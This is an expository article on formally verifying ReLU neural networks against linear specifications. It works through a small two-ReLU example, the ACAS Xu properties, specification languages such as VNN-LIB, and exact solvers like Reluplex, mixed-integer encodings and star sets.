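# Formally verifying neural networks against linear first-order specifications: algorithms, scale and limits

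## The verification question and a small worked example

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove, by computation, that it behaves as required on every input in some set, which is usually infinite. A program called a verifier takes the trained network and a specification, which consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. It returns a proof, an input that violates the specification, or no result. Most verifiers work with conditions made of linear inequalities, such as upper and lower limits on each input or the requirement that one output exceed another.

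The first attempts at verification date from the early 2000s and mostly concerned avionics, according to Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*. They credit a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella with making verification practical. Interest grew after 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that minimal changes to a correctly classified input can make even an accurate network misclassify it. Dedicated tools could still handle only tiny networks, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, before *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver for networks with 300 hidden units.

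### What a network computes

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every coordinate of the result. Training sets the weights and biases; for the verifier they are constants. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

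ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. If h0 is the input x, hidden layer i computes hi = ReLU(Wi · h(i−1) + bi), and the output layer usually omits the ReLU. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be one linear function, and standard methods for linear inequalities could check any linear specification directly.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main algorithms work:

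- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the specification is y ≤ 2.5. At the input (0.5, −1), z1 is −0.5 and z2 is 1.5, so the first ReLU gives 0, the second gives 1.5, and y is 1.5. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same first layer in its running example.

The specification holds. A sum of two ReLUs is the largest of four numbers: 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. In this network, they are 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None exceeds 2 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and y reaches 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2], and its maximum is 0.5 below the limit.

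That argument requires writing out every combination of ReLUs. Two ReLUs give four candidates, but a sum of 300 ReLUs would give 2^300. An algorithm needs to prove that y ≤ 2.5 without listing every combination or trying every point of the square.

Even small networks can be hard to understand. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describe a network with two inputs and three ReLUs whose weights are all 0, 1 or −1, and which computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the same layout but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network outputs 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). It looks like it computes the maximum with a small error, but three values are not enough to determine how large the error gets on other inputs.

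### Testing, attacking and proving

A test checks one input vector without checking the rest of the admissible set, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out. Suppose the specification for the small network were y ≤ 1.99. It would be false, since y equals 2 whenever x1 = 1. But the inputs that violate it fill only about 0.25% of the square, so 100 random tests would have about a 78% chance of missing them all.

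An adversarial attack is a more directed search. It is usually used to find an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network assigns to a different class. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes small steps in the direction that worsens the output fastest, and moves the point back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For y ≤ 1.99, the steps from most starting points lead to the edge x1 = 1 and a counterexample. But in one quarter of the square, z1 and z2 are both negative, so both ReLUs output zero and small changes to the input don't affect y. A search that starts there has no direction to follow.

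Restarting from other points fixes this in two dimensions, but in a large network a failed attack is not a proof, however many restarts it uses. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes SoundnessBench, a set of problems that makes use of this limitation. Every problem has a counterexample, and the designers made some of these counterexamples hard for projected gradient descent to find. A tool that reports a proof on one of these problems probably has a bug.

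### The formal statement

Let f be the function that the network computes, from n inputs to m outputs. Write P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem as deciding whether

for all x: P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

In the simplest linear case, P is a list of inequalities A·x ≤ b that defines the set X of allowed inputs, and Q is a list of inequalities C·y ≤ d. The question is then whether C·f(x) ≤ d for every x in X. For the small network, A·x ≤ b is the four limits on x1 and x2, and C·y ≤ d is the single inequality y ≤ 2.5. More general specifications may join inequalities with "or" as well as "and".

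A claim about every x fails exactly when some x contradicts it. The specification therefore holds if and only if there is no counterexample, meaning no x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. Verifiers work on this second form. It replaces a statement about infinitely many inputs with a question about a finite list of constraints: do they have a common solution? For the small network the list is:

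- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = max(0, z1) and a2 = max(0, z2)
- y = a1 + a2 and y > 2.5

The specification holds if no choice of values satisfies all of these constraints. Otherwise, any satisfying values of x1 and x2 form a counterexample. All the constraints are linear except the two on the third line, which make the problem hard. When a postcondition consists of several inequalities joined by "and", a counterexample needs to violate only one of them, so a verifier can run a separate search for each.

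The double negation also appears in the field's terminology. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, uses specification files that describe the counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A result of "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, therefore means that no counterexample exists and the specification holds. "Sat" means that the tool has found a counterexample.

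### Three answers, soundness and completeness

A verifier can return "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown". In VNN-COMP, each instance consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. A tool scores zero points on an instance if it returns "unknown", runs out of time or crashes.

A counterexample is the easier of the two definite answers to check, because anyone can run the network on it once and look at the output. A "verified" answer has no equally quick check, because it covers all the inputs, including those nobody ran. Its value therefore depends on the method that produced it.

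A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm sound if every "true" it returns is correct, and complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Neither property is useful without the other, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that always returned "verified" would be complete under the paper's definition.

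SuperSimple, one of the entrants that Ladner and colleagues list, is sound by design but incomplete. It begins with a gradient attack. If that fails, it uses bound propagation, which passes bounds through the layers to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the outputs. It returns "unknown" when these bounds are too loose to decide. On the small network, a guaranteed upper bound of 2.3 on y would settle the specification, but an upper bound of 3, though also correct, would not.

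SobolBox, another entrant, has the opposite weakness. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and treats the range of outputs it finds as the full range. The true range may extend further, so its developer describes its "unsat" results as "high-confidence but unsound".

Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of Reluplex are sound and complete. The proof applies to exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point numbers for speed, and they acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness. Completeness also does not limit running time, so a complete verifier can still time out without an answer.

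### ACAS Xu, the first realistic case

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses measurements of the aircraft's own motion and of an approaching aircraft, the intruder, to recommend a horizontal manoeuvre. Its developers had stored the recommendations in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. Neural networks trained to replace the table needed less than 3 megabytes.

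There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest.

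Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because their inputs vary continuously and a wrong advisory could lie between any two simulated points. They checked ten properties instead. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities on the inputs, the precondition reads:

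| Input | Meaning | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder, in feet | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 |
| θ | direction of the intruder relative to own heading, in radians | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to own heading, in radians | ψ ≥ 3.10 |
| v_own | own speed, in feet per second | v_own ≥ 980 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder, in feet per second | v_int ≥ 960 |

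Angles run from −π to π, so a ψ of at least 3.10 means the intruder's heading is within about two and a half degrees of directly opposite. At these speeds and distances, the two aircraft would meet in the horizontal plane in less than a second.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. In other words, at least one of the other four scores must be lower:

y_weak-left < y_clear, or y_weak-right < y_clear, or y_strong-left < y_clear, or y_strong-right < y_clear.

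A counterexample must violate all four alternatives of the postcondition at once, so it is an input within the table's limits for which y_clear is less than or equal to each of the other scores. The verifier can check these four constraints together in one search.

Katz and colleagues checked property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks, and Reluplex proved it for all 42. They left out the three networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the loss of vertical separation was at least 60 seconds away. Under property 7, one network must never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. This property covers almost every position and speed the inputs can express, and the solver ran out of time on it. Property 8 concerns a network whose previous advisory was "weak left", again with large vertical separation, and requires it to repeat that advisory or give "clear of conflict".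 The solver found a counterexample, an input for which the network's advisory differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the researchers planned to retrain the network to remove it.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as the field's oldest benchmark, and it is still in use. The 2026 competition included all 45 of its networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, in 186 instances.

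## What linear first-order specifications can and cannot say

Most verifiers accept specifications from a small part of linear real arithmetic, a logic whose variables stand for real numbers and whose basic statements are linear inequalities, such as 2·x1 − x2 ≤ 3. A formula can multiply a variable by a fixed number, but not by another variable. It can join inequalities with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and it can put the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" in front of a variable. "First-order" means that these quantifiers range over individual numbers, not over sets or functions. To write specifications about networks, Bollig adds the basic statement N(x) = y, which is true when the network N outputs y on the input x.

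For ReLU networks this addition is only a shorthand. Each y = ReLU(z) can be replaced by

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z),

and doing this for every neuron turns the whole network into a formula of linear inequalities. Linear real arithmetic is decidable, which means that an algorithm exists that settles every formula in finite time. Other activation functions may not have this guarantee. For networks that can also use the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, Bollig shows that deciding the full logic is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which is still open.

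### One block of quantifiers

Practical tools decide specifications that start with a single block of "for all" quantifiers, followed by inequalities joined with "and" and "or". The search for a counterexample then has a single block of "there is" quantifiers. Bollig proves that this search is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

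Some natural requirements need two different quantifiers. "For every state there is an action that keeps the system safe" is one example. To see why this is harder, treat x1 in the small network as the state and x2 as the action, and require:

for all x1 there is an x2 such that y ≤ 1.

This is false, and x1 = 0.6 is a counterexample. Running the network once at x1 = 0.6 doesn't confirm the counterexample, because every x2 must give an output above 1. Here the proof is short, since y is never less than 2·x1 = 1.2. In a large network, checking a single counterexample would itself be a verification problem.

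*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) relates this difficulty to the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and coNP on the first level. For piecewise linear networks, checking a specification with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is no higher than level k. Most researchers believe that each level is harder than the one below. An engineer can avoid the second quantifier by naming the rule or network that chooses the action and verifying that its choice is safe in every state. This new specification is stronger than the original, so it can fail even when a safe action always exists.

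A plain "for all" also can't express what share of inputs satisfies a condition. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a quantitative property as a set of inputs, a set of outputs and a proportion p. The property holds if the network maps at least a proportion p of the input set, by volume, into the output set. In the small network, y ≤ 1.99 is false as a universal claim but true on more than 99% of the square. Most verifiers compute a set containing all possible outputs, which doesn't show how much of the input set maps to the required outputs.

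### Robustness, output bounds and rules

Local robustness is the standard specification for classifiers. Take an input c that the network assigns to class k, and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to each coordinate. The specification is:

for all x: if |xi − ci| ≤ ε for every coordinate i, then fk(x) > fj(x) for every other class j.

Each absolute value stands for two linear inequalities, so the allowed inputs form a box around c. With ten classes, a counterexample is an input in this box for which one or more of the nine other classes scores at least as high as class k.

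Suppose the small network labels an input "high" when y ≥ 1. At (0.6, 0) the output is 1.2. In a box of radius 0.1 around this point, both ReLUs are always active, so the network reduces to y = 2·x1. The smallest output in a box of radius ε is therefore 2·(0.6 − ε), which falls to 1 at ε = 0.1, so the label is robust up to exactly that radius.

Other distances can change the logic that the specification needs. The Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, can still be expressed linearly with extra variables, but the Euclidean distance is nonlinear because it contains squares. Cordeiro and colleagues also define robustness without classes, by requiring that the output vector move by no more than δ, though a small movement can still change the class if two scores are close.

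Output bounds, such as y ≤ 2.5, are simpler. They have the general form "for all x, if l ≤ x ≤ u, then L ≤ f(x) ≤ U". If-then rules, such as the ACAS Xu properties, put a domain expert's conditions in both the "if" and the "then". A rule for head-on encounters might apply when the aircraft would meet within five seconds, which is the linear condition ρ ≤ 5·(v_own + v_int). The intruder's sideways offset, ρ·sin θ, is not linear, so a rule about it has to approximate the intended region with boxes of distances and angles.

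### Comparing two runs

Some requirements concern how two outputs relate to each other. A network that estimates credit risk should perhaps never lower its estimate when a person's debt rises and everything else stays the same. For the first input of a two-input network, this monotonicity requirement is:

for all x and x′: if x1 ≤ x1′ and x2 = x2′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Bollig writes fairness in the same way, as a requirement that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, get the same decision. Equivalence requires two networks to choose the same class, or give outputs within δ of each other, when given the same input. Checking this is useful when a smaller or retrained network is meant to replace an existing one.

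Placing two copies of the network side by side reduces all of these to the basic form. The combined network takes x and x′ as one input, applies the same weights to each half, and outputs both results. The precondition links the two halves of the input and the postcondition compares the two outputs, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

The small network becomes one with four inputs and four ReLUs. Raising x1 raises both z1 and z2, so y never falls and the network is monotone in x1. It is not monotone in x2. The inputs (0, −1) and (0, 0) are a counterexample, because y is 1 at the first and 0 at the second.

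The reduction is simple, but the combined problem can be much harder to solve. If a verifier bounds the two copies separately, each output lies between 0 and 2, so the difference could be anything from −2 to 2. That range is too wide to prove monotonicity in x1. The verifier has to account for the two runs sharing weights and nearly sharing inputs.

Global robustness requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, wherever they lie in the input space. Almost no useful classifier satisfies this requirement as stated. If the allowed inputs form a connected region and the network assigns more than one class, two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close.

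Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the network's confidence to handle inputs near the decision boundary. An earlier definition required that no small change to an input turn a high-confidence classification into a different one, even one with low confidence. They found this too strict even for networks that seemed secure. Their weaker version requires two nearby inputs to get the same class only when both classifications are confident, which suits systems that pass low-confidence cases to a person. With two classes, requiring at least 90% confidence is a linear condition, because it means that one score exceeds the other by at least about 2.2. With more classes, the condition is not linear, and a verifier has to approximate it.

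Their tool, TwoSafe, passes both runs through the network together and computes a separate bound on the difference between them. It handled networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a wide layer, or six layers of 50 ReLUs, and up to 561 inputs. The previous best method had reached 15 ReLUs. One of the test networks classifies particles in real time at CERN, and another recognises human activities from wearable sensors. Athavale and colleagues note that tools for local robustness handle larger networks, with thousands of neurons.

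"First-order" could also suggest first derivatives, and some useful properties concern the gradient. A Lipschitz bound K limits the change in output, |f(x) − f(x′)|, to at most K times the distance between x and x′. A ReLU network has a constant gradient wherever its activation pattern is fixed, so a bound on the gradients of all patterns that occur gives a Lipschitz bound. In the small network, these gradients are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). The first coordinate is never negative, which proves again that y is monotone in x1, but the second takes both signs, so y is not monotone in x2. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, the smallest valid K is 2. A verifier can also check monotonicity or a given K without derivatives, by comparing two copies of the network.

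### The VNN-LIB format

VNN-LIB is the standard text format for these specifications. The network is stored separately in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models. Version 1.0 is easy for a program to read, but Cordeiro and colleagues list several shortcomings. A file can refer to only one network and cannot refer to its hidden neurons. The file describes the counterexample, so whoever writes it has to negate the specification by hand. A robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines for a small image, because every pixel needs its own limits.

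The format also lacked an official grammar, and developers wrote tools that accepted different variants. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it had the same arithmetic operations as its successor. They probably disagree because no grammar defined what a valid file was.

Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a precise definition of what each query means, which its designers checked for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. A query can use several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can put conditions on hidden neurons. The monotonicity question for x1 looks like this, leaving out the limits that keep the inputs between −1 and 1:

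```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x1. The line "equal-to f" means that both declarations refer to the same network file. A similar declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect this information to make verification much faster, because a tool can reuse bounds from one copy in the other.

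If a specification uses the type "real", the tool may treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network uses rounded ones. An author who doesn't accept this difference can specify a type such as float32 instead.

Version 2.0 also allows products of variables, so the format is no longer purely linear. It still has no explicit quantifiers. Every query is a check for whether some input satisfies all the assertions, so the format cannot express "for every state there is an action". In VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the regular track came with a version 2.0 specification, but tools used version 1.0 instead when they didn't support a construct. The organisers want to move to 2.0 completely in 2027.

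### Moving part of the specification into the network

Authors could already get around some limits of version 1.0 by adding calculations to the network file. Suppose we want to prove that the small network's output y stays within 0.5 of x1 + 0.5. This is true because y equals x1 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|. But the condition compares an input with an output, which is awkward for a tool designed for separate limits on each. The author can add an output e = y − x1 − 0.5 and require −0.5 ≤ e ≤ 0.5. The network can carry x1 to the last layer as ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1), which always equals x1.

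The LinearizeNN benchmark in VNN-COMP tests in a similar way whether a network stays close to a linear approximation. The ml4acopf benchmark uses the same idea for a nonlinear specification. Its networks predict operating points for an electrical grid, which must satisfy physical equations with products and trigonometric functions. The benchmark puts these equations into the network file, so the specification only has to limit how far the prediction violates them.

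The problem is still difficult because the verifier now has to bound the added functions. Roy and colleagues also object that the verified file is no longer the deployed one. If the added layers contain a mistake, the tool may produce a valid proof of a property other than the intended one.

### Boxes around data points

Nobody can write down linear inequalities that hold for exactly the images of a handwritten 7. Robustness specifications avoid this problem by starting from a labelled image and requiring the network to give the same label to every input in a small box around it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the union of such boxes as the most common approximation to the inputs a network will receive in use.

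*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) argues that boxes around training images are a poor approximation of the set of inputs that should share a label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, verified boxes around the training images covered 0% of the test images. In one example, the largest pixel difference between a training image of a 1 and an adversarial image was 0.2, so any verified box around that training image must have a radius below 0.2. A test image of a 1 differed by more than that, even though this was its closest training image. Such large differences are unsurprising, since moving a pen stroke slightly can turn a white pixel black.

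Geng and colleagues propose specifying inputs by the neurons they activate inside the network. Their neural activation pattern for a class requires some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free. To find it, they run the training images of that class through the network and keep each neuron that is in the same state for at least a fraction δ of them. The specification is that, for all x, if x follows the pattern for class k, then fk(x) > fj(x) for every other class j.

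Such a region need not be a box. In the small network, the pattern "both ReLUs active" describes the triangle where x1 is greater than |x2|, which is a quarter of the square. On MNIST, a verified pattern could cover up to 84% of the test images of a class. The choice of δ matters a great deal, as the results for the digit 0 show:

| δ | Test images of 0 that follow the pattern (of 980) | Images of other digits that follow it |
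|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 |

Lowering δ puts more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images fit it.

In a follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove from the pattern any neurons the proof doesn't need, so that it covers more inputs. In a slice of ACAS Xu where the correct advice is "weak left", boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region, while a reduced pattern learned from the whole region covered 32.43%. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate such patterns but not verify them.

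However, the patterns come from the network under test, which weakens them as specifications. If the network has learned to treat some 7s as 1s, the pattern for 1 may include them, and the proof will still succeed. In the 2022 paper, for example, a test image labelled 7 follows the verified pattern for 1. The paper presents this as an example of imperfect data, but the proof alone doesn't show whether the label or the network is wrong. A person also can't easily tell whether a list of neuron states matches the intended concept.

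### The embedding gap

A specification is even harder to interpret when the network's inputs are not naturally numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between real objects and the vectors that represent them the embedding gap. Their simplest example is an input that can be "yes" or "no", coded as 0 and 1. Listing the two values as alternatives is exact, but takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs. Specifications usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1 instead, so the verifier also has to consider meaningless values such as 0.97 and may return a counterexample that can never occur.

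This gap is much wider for text. A text classifier often works on a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that another model, the encoder, computes from the sentence. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues list among the problems that tools attempted in 2026, contains small classifiers of this kind. Its specifications require the classifier to assign the right class to every embedding in a box.

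Nearly all points in a box of embeddings correspond to no sentence, because the box contains a continuum of points and there are only countably many sentences. A counterexample in the box may therefore be a vector that no text produces. A proof covers every sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, but there may be very few of these beyond the sentences used to construct it.

Suppose a classifier should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. "Are you a robot?" and "Is there a person on the other end?" mean nearly the same thing, but their embeddings may be far apart. A box large enough to contain both could also contain "Do you sell robots?", which belongs in a different class. The specification would then be wrong even if the verifier proved that the network satisfies it. A box drawn around the embeddings of many paraphrases covers those paraphrases, but running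 the classifier on each one would check them without a verifier. The proof's added value depends on how many other sentences with the same meaning fall in the box. That depends on the encoder, which is not part of the verified network.

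## Exact solvers: case splitting and integer programming

An activation pattern assigns each ReLU to either its zero side (z ≤ 0) or its active side (z ≥ 0). Within a pattern, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and linear inequalities define which inputs belong to the pattern. Searching one pattern for a counterexample is therefore a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for linear programs, and standard software routinely solves large ones.

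The small network has four patterns, so four linear programs settle the specification y ≤ 2.5:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2, along the edge x1 = 1 |
| active | zero | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| zero | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
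| zero | zero | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four regions cover the whole square and y never exceeds 2, so the specification holds. If the limit were 1.99, any of the first three programs would return a counterexample.

Only unstable neurons, whose input can take both signs, need two cases. With n of them there are up to 2^n on/off patterns, though many may never occur. In a network with two inputs and one layer of 300 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a line, and 300 lines cut the plane into at most 45,151 regions, each with its own pattern. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the maximum for such a layer rises to about 20 billion. Exact solvers therefore try to rule out large groups of patterns without checking each one.

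### Reluplex

The first verifiers of this kind used general-purpose solvers. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver extends this to formulas about numbers. As Leofante and colleagues describe, the SMT solver replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable, and a SAT solver assigns values to these variables. A second program then checks whether the chosen inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, this program returns the conflicting inequalities as a new constraint, which prevents the SAT solver from choosing the same combination again.

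A ReLU fits into this scheme as an "or" between its two cases, but with n ReLUs the solver may have to go through all 2^n combinations. Katz and colleagues tried four SMT solvers on two ACAS Xu networks, with eight simple queries. The task in each was to find an input that would push one output above a given value, and all eight had a solution. With four hours per query, two of the solvers solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it had to split cases only on the queries that timed out. Reluplex solved all eight, in between 2 and 93 seconds.

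Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may be outside their limits, and simplex repairs those one at a time. Reluplex treats the input z and the output a of each ReLU as separate variables, and also allows their values to temporarily violate a = max(0, z).

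Suppose the specification for the small network were y < 1.5, so that a counterexample needs y ≥ 1.5. One possible run is:

1. Set every variable to 0. All the equations hold, but y is below 1.5.
2. Raise y to 1.5. Since y = a1 + a2, raise a1 to 1.5 too.
3. The first ReLU is now wrong, because a1 is 1.5 and z1 is 0. Raise z1 to 1.5. Since z1 = x1 + x2, raise x1 to 1.5.
4. x1 is above its limit of 1. Lower it to 1 and raise x2 to 0.5. This keeps z1 at 1.5 and makes z2 equal to 0.5.
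5. The second ReLU is wrong, because z2 is 0.5 and a2 is 0. Raise a2 to 0.5, which raises y to 2.

Every constraint now holds, so (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, and the solver found it without splitting any ReLU into cases.

Sometimes each repair undoes an earlier one. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits that ReLU when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. It then solves one problem with z ≤ 0 and another with z ≥ 0. If neither has a solution, the original problem has none either.

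The solver also tightens the bounds on variables, which can determine whether a ReLU is active or inactive without a split. Tightening is enough to prove the original specification, y ≤ 2.5. Neither z1 nor z2 can exceed 2, so neither a1 nor a2 can. A counterexample with y > 2.5 would therefore need both a1 and a2 to be above 0.5, so both ReLUs would be active. But then y is 2·x1, which is at most 2, so there is no counterexample. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs determined the states of all the others.

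When tightened limits contradict each other, the solver finds which split caused the contradiction. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused it, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once, without trying their other cases.

These are the results for the ten ACAS Xu properties, with times and splits added up over the networks that gave an answer:

| Property | Result | Time (hours) | Case splits |
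|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | proved on 42 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | proved on 42 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | proved on 1 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | proved on 1 | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | timed out on 1 | – | – |
| 8 | counterexample on 1 | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | proved on 1 | 27.7 | 227,002 |
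| 10 | proved on 1 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable behaviour, which means the specification was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue to recommend a turn after the danger has passed.

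Planet, which Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017, uses a SAT solver to choose the cases and a linear relaxation of each ReLU to rule out many unfinished patterns at once. Marabou, the 2019 successor to Reluplex, supports piecewise linear functions other than ReLU and can divide a problem among several processors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, is still built like an SMT solver, according to Ladner and colleagues.

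### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, write out how to encode a ReLU this way. For the first neuron of the small network, with z1 between −2 and 2, the constraints are:

- a1 − s1 = x1 + x2
- 0 ≤ a1 ≤ 2·(1 − d1)
- 0 ≤ s1 ≤ 2·d1
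- d1 is 0 or 1

The variable s1 holds the negative part of z1. If d1 = 0, the third line makes s1 zero, so a1 = x1 + x2 and the neuron is active. If d1 = 1, the second line makes a1 zero, so x1 + x2 = −s1 and the neuron is inactive. The second neuron has the same constraints with x1 − x2 in place of x1 + x2. Maximising a1 + a2 then gives 2, the exact answer.

A solver for these programs first allows d1 and d2 to take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For the small network, the linear program has a maximum of 3, which is too high to prove y ≤ 2.5, so the solver must start fixing d1 and d2 at 0 or 1.

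The constant 2 in the constraints is the largest absolute value z1 can reach. A larger constant would also be correct but would make the first step much less useful. With 1000 instead of 2 for both neurons, the fractional maximum rises from 3 to 1001. Tight bounds on each neuron's input are therefore important. Sälzer and Lange note that such bounds exist only if the specification limits the network's inputs.

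Good bounds also reduce the number of binary variables. In the box of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0), where both ReLUs are always active, the encoding needs no binary variables and one linear program gives the exact range of y.

Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used these observations in 2019 to check much larger networks, some with over 100,000 ReLUs. They determined exactly how robust an MNIST classifier was to changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved that the others had none. An attack alone would have given only a lower limit on that percentage. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of VNN-COMP 2026, still uses their formulation for smaller networks, together with bounds from faster methods.

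### Exact sets of outputs

Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding look for a single counterexample. Another exact method computes the set of all possible outputs by passing the set of inputs through the network layer by layer. The tools NNV and nnenum do this with star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, some direction vectors v1 to vk, and linear inequalities on the coefficients α1 to αk. It contains every point

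c + α1·v1 + … + αk·vk

whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. A linear layer only changes the centre and the directions, which takes a few matrix multiplications. If a ReLU's input has the same sign throughout the set, the ReLU either leaves that coordinate unchanged or sets it to zero. Otherwise the set splits in two. One part gets the extra inequality z ≥ 0, and the other gets z ≤ 0 and has its coordinate set to zero.

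In the small network, the coefficients are x1 and x2, and the initial set is the square. The two ReLUs split it into four stars, one for each row of the first table. The outputs of the first three range from 0 to 2 and the output of the fourth is always 0, so the exact set of outputs is [0, 2].

Because the coefficients still refer to the original inputs, the method can also describe the full set of counterexamples. For the false specification y ≤ 1.99, the first star gives the strip where x1 > 0.995. The second and third add two tiny triangles near the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). An engineer repairing a network may learn more from these regions than from a single counterexample.

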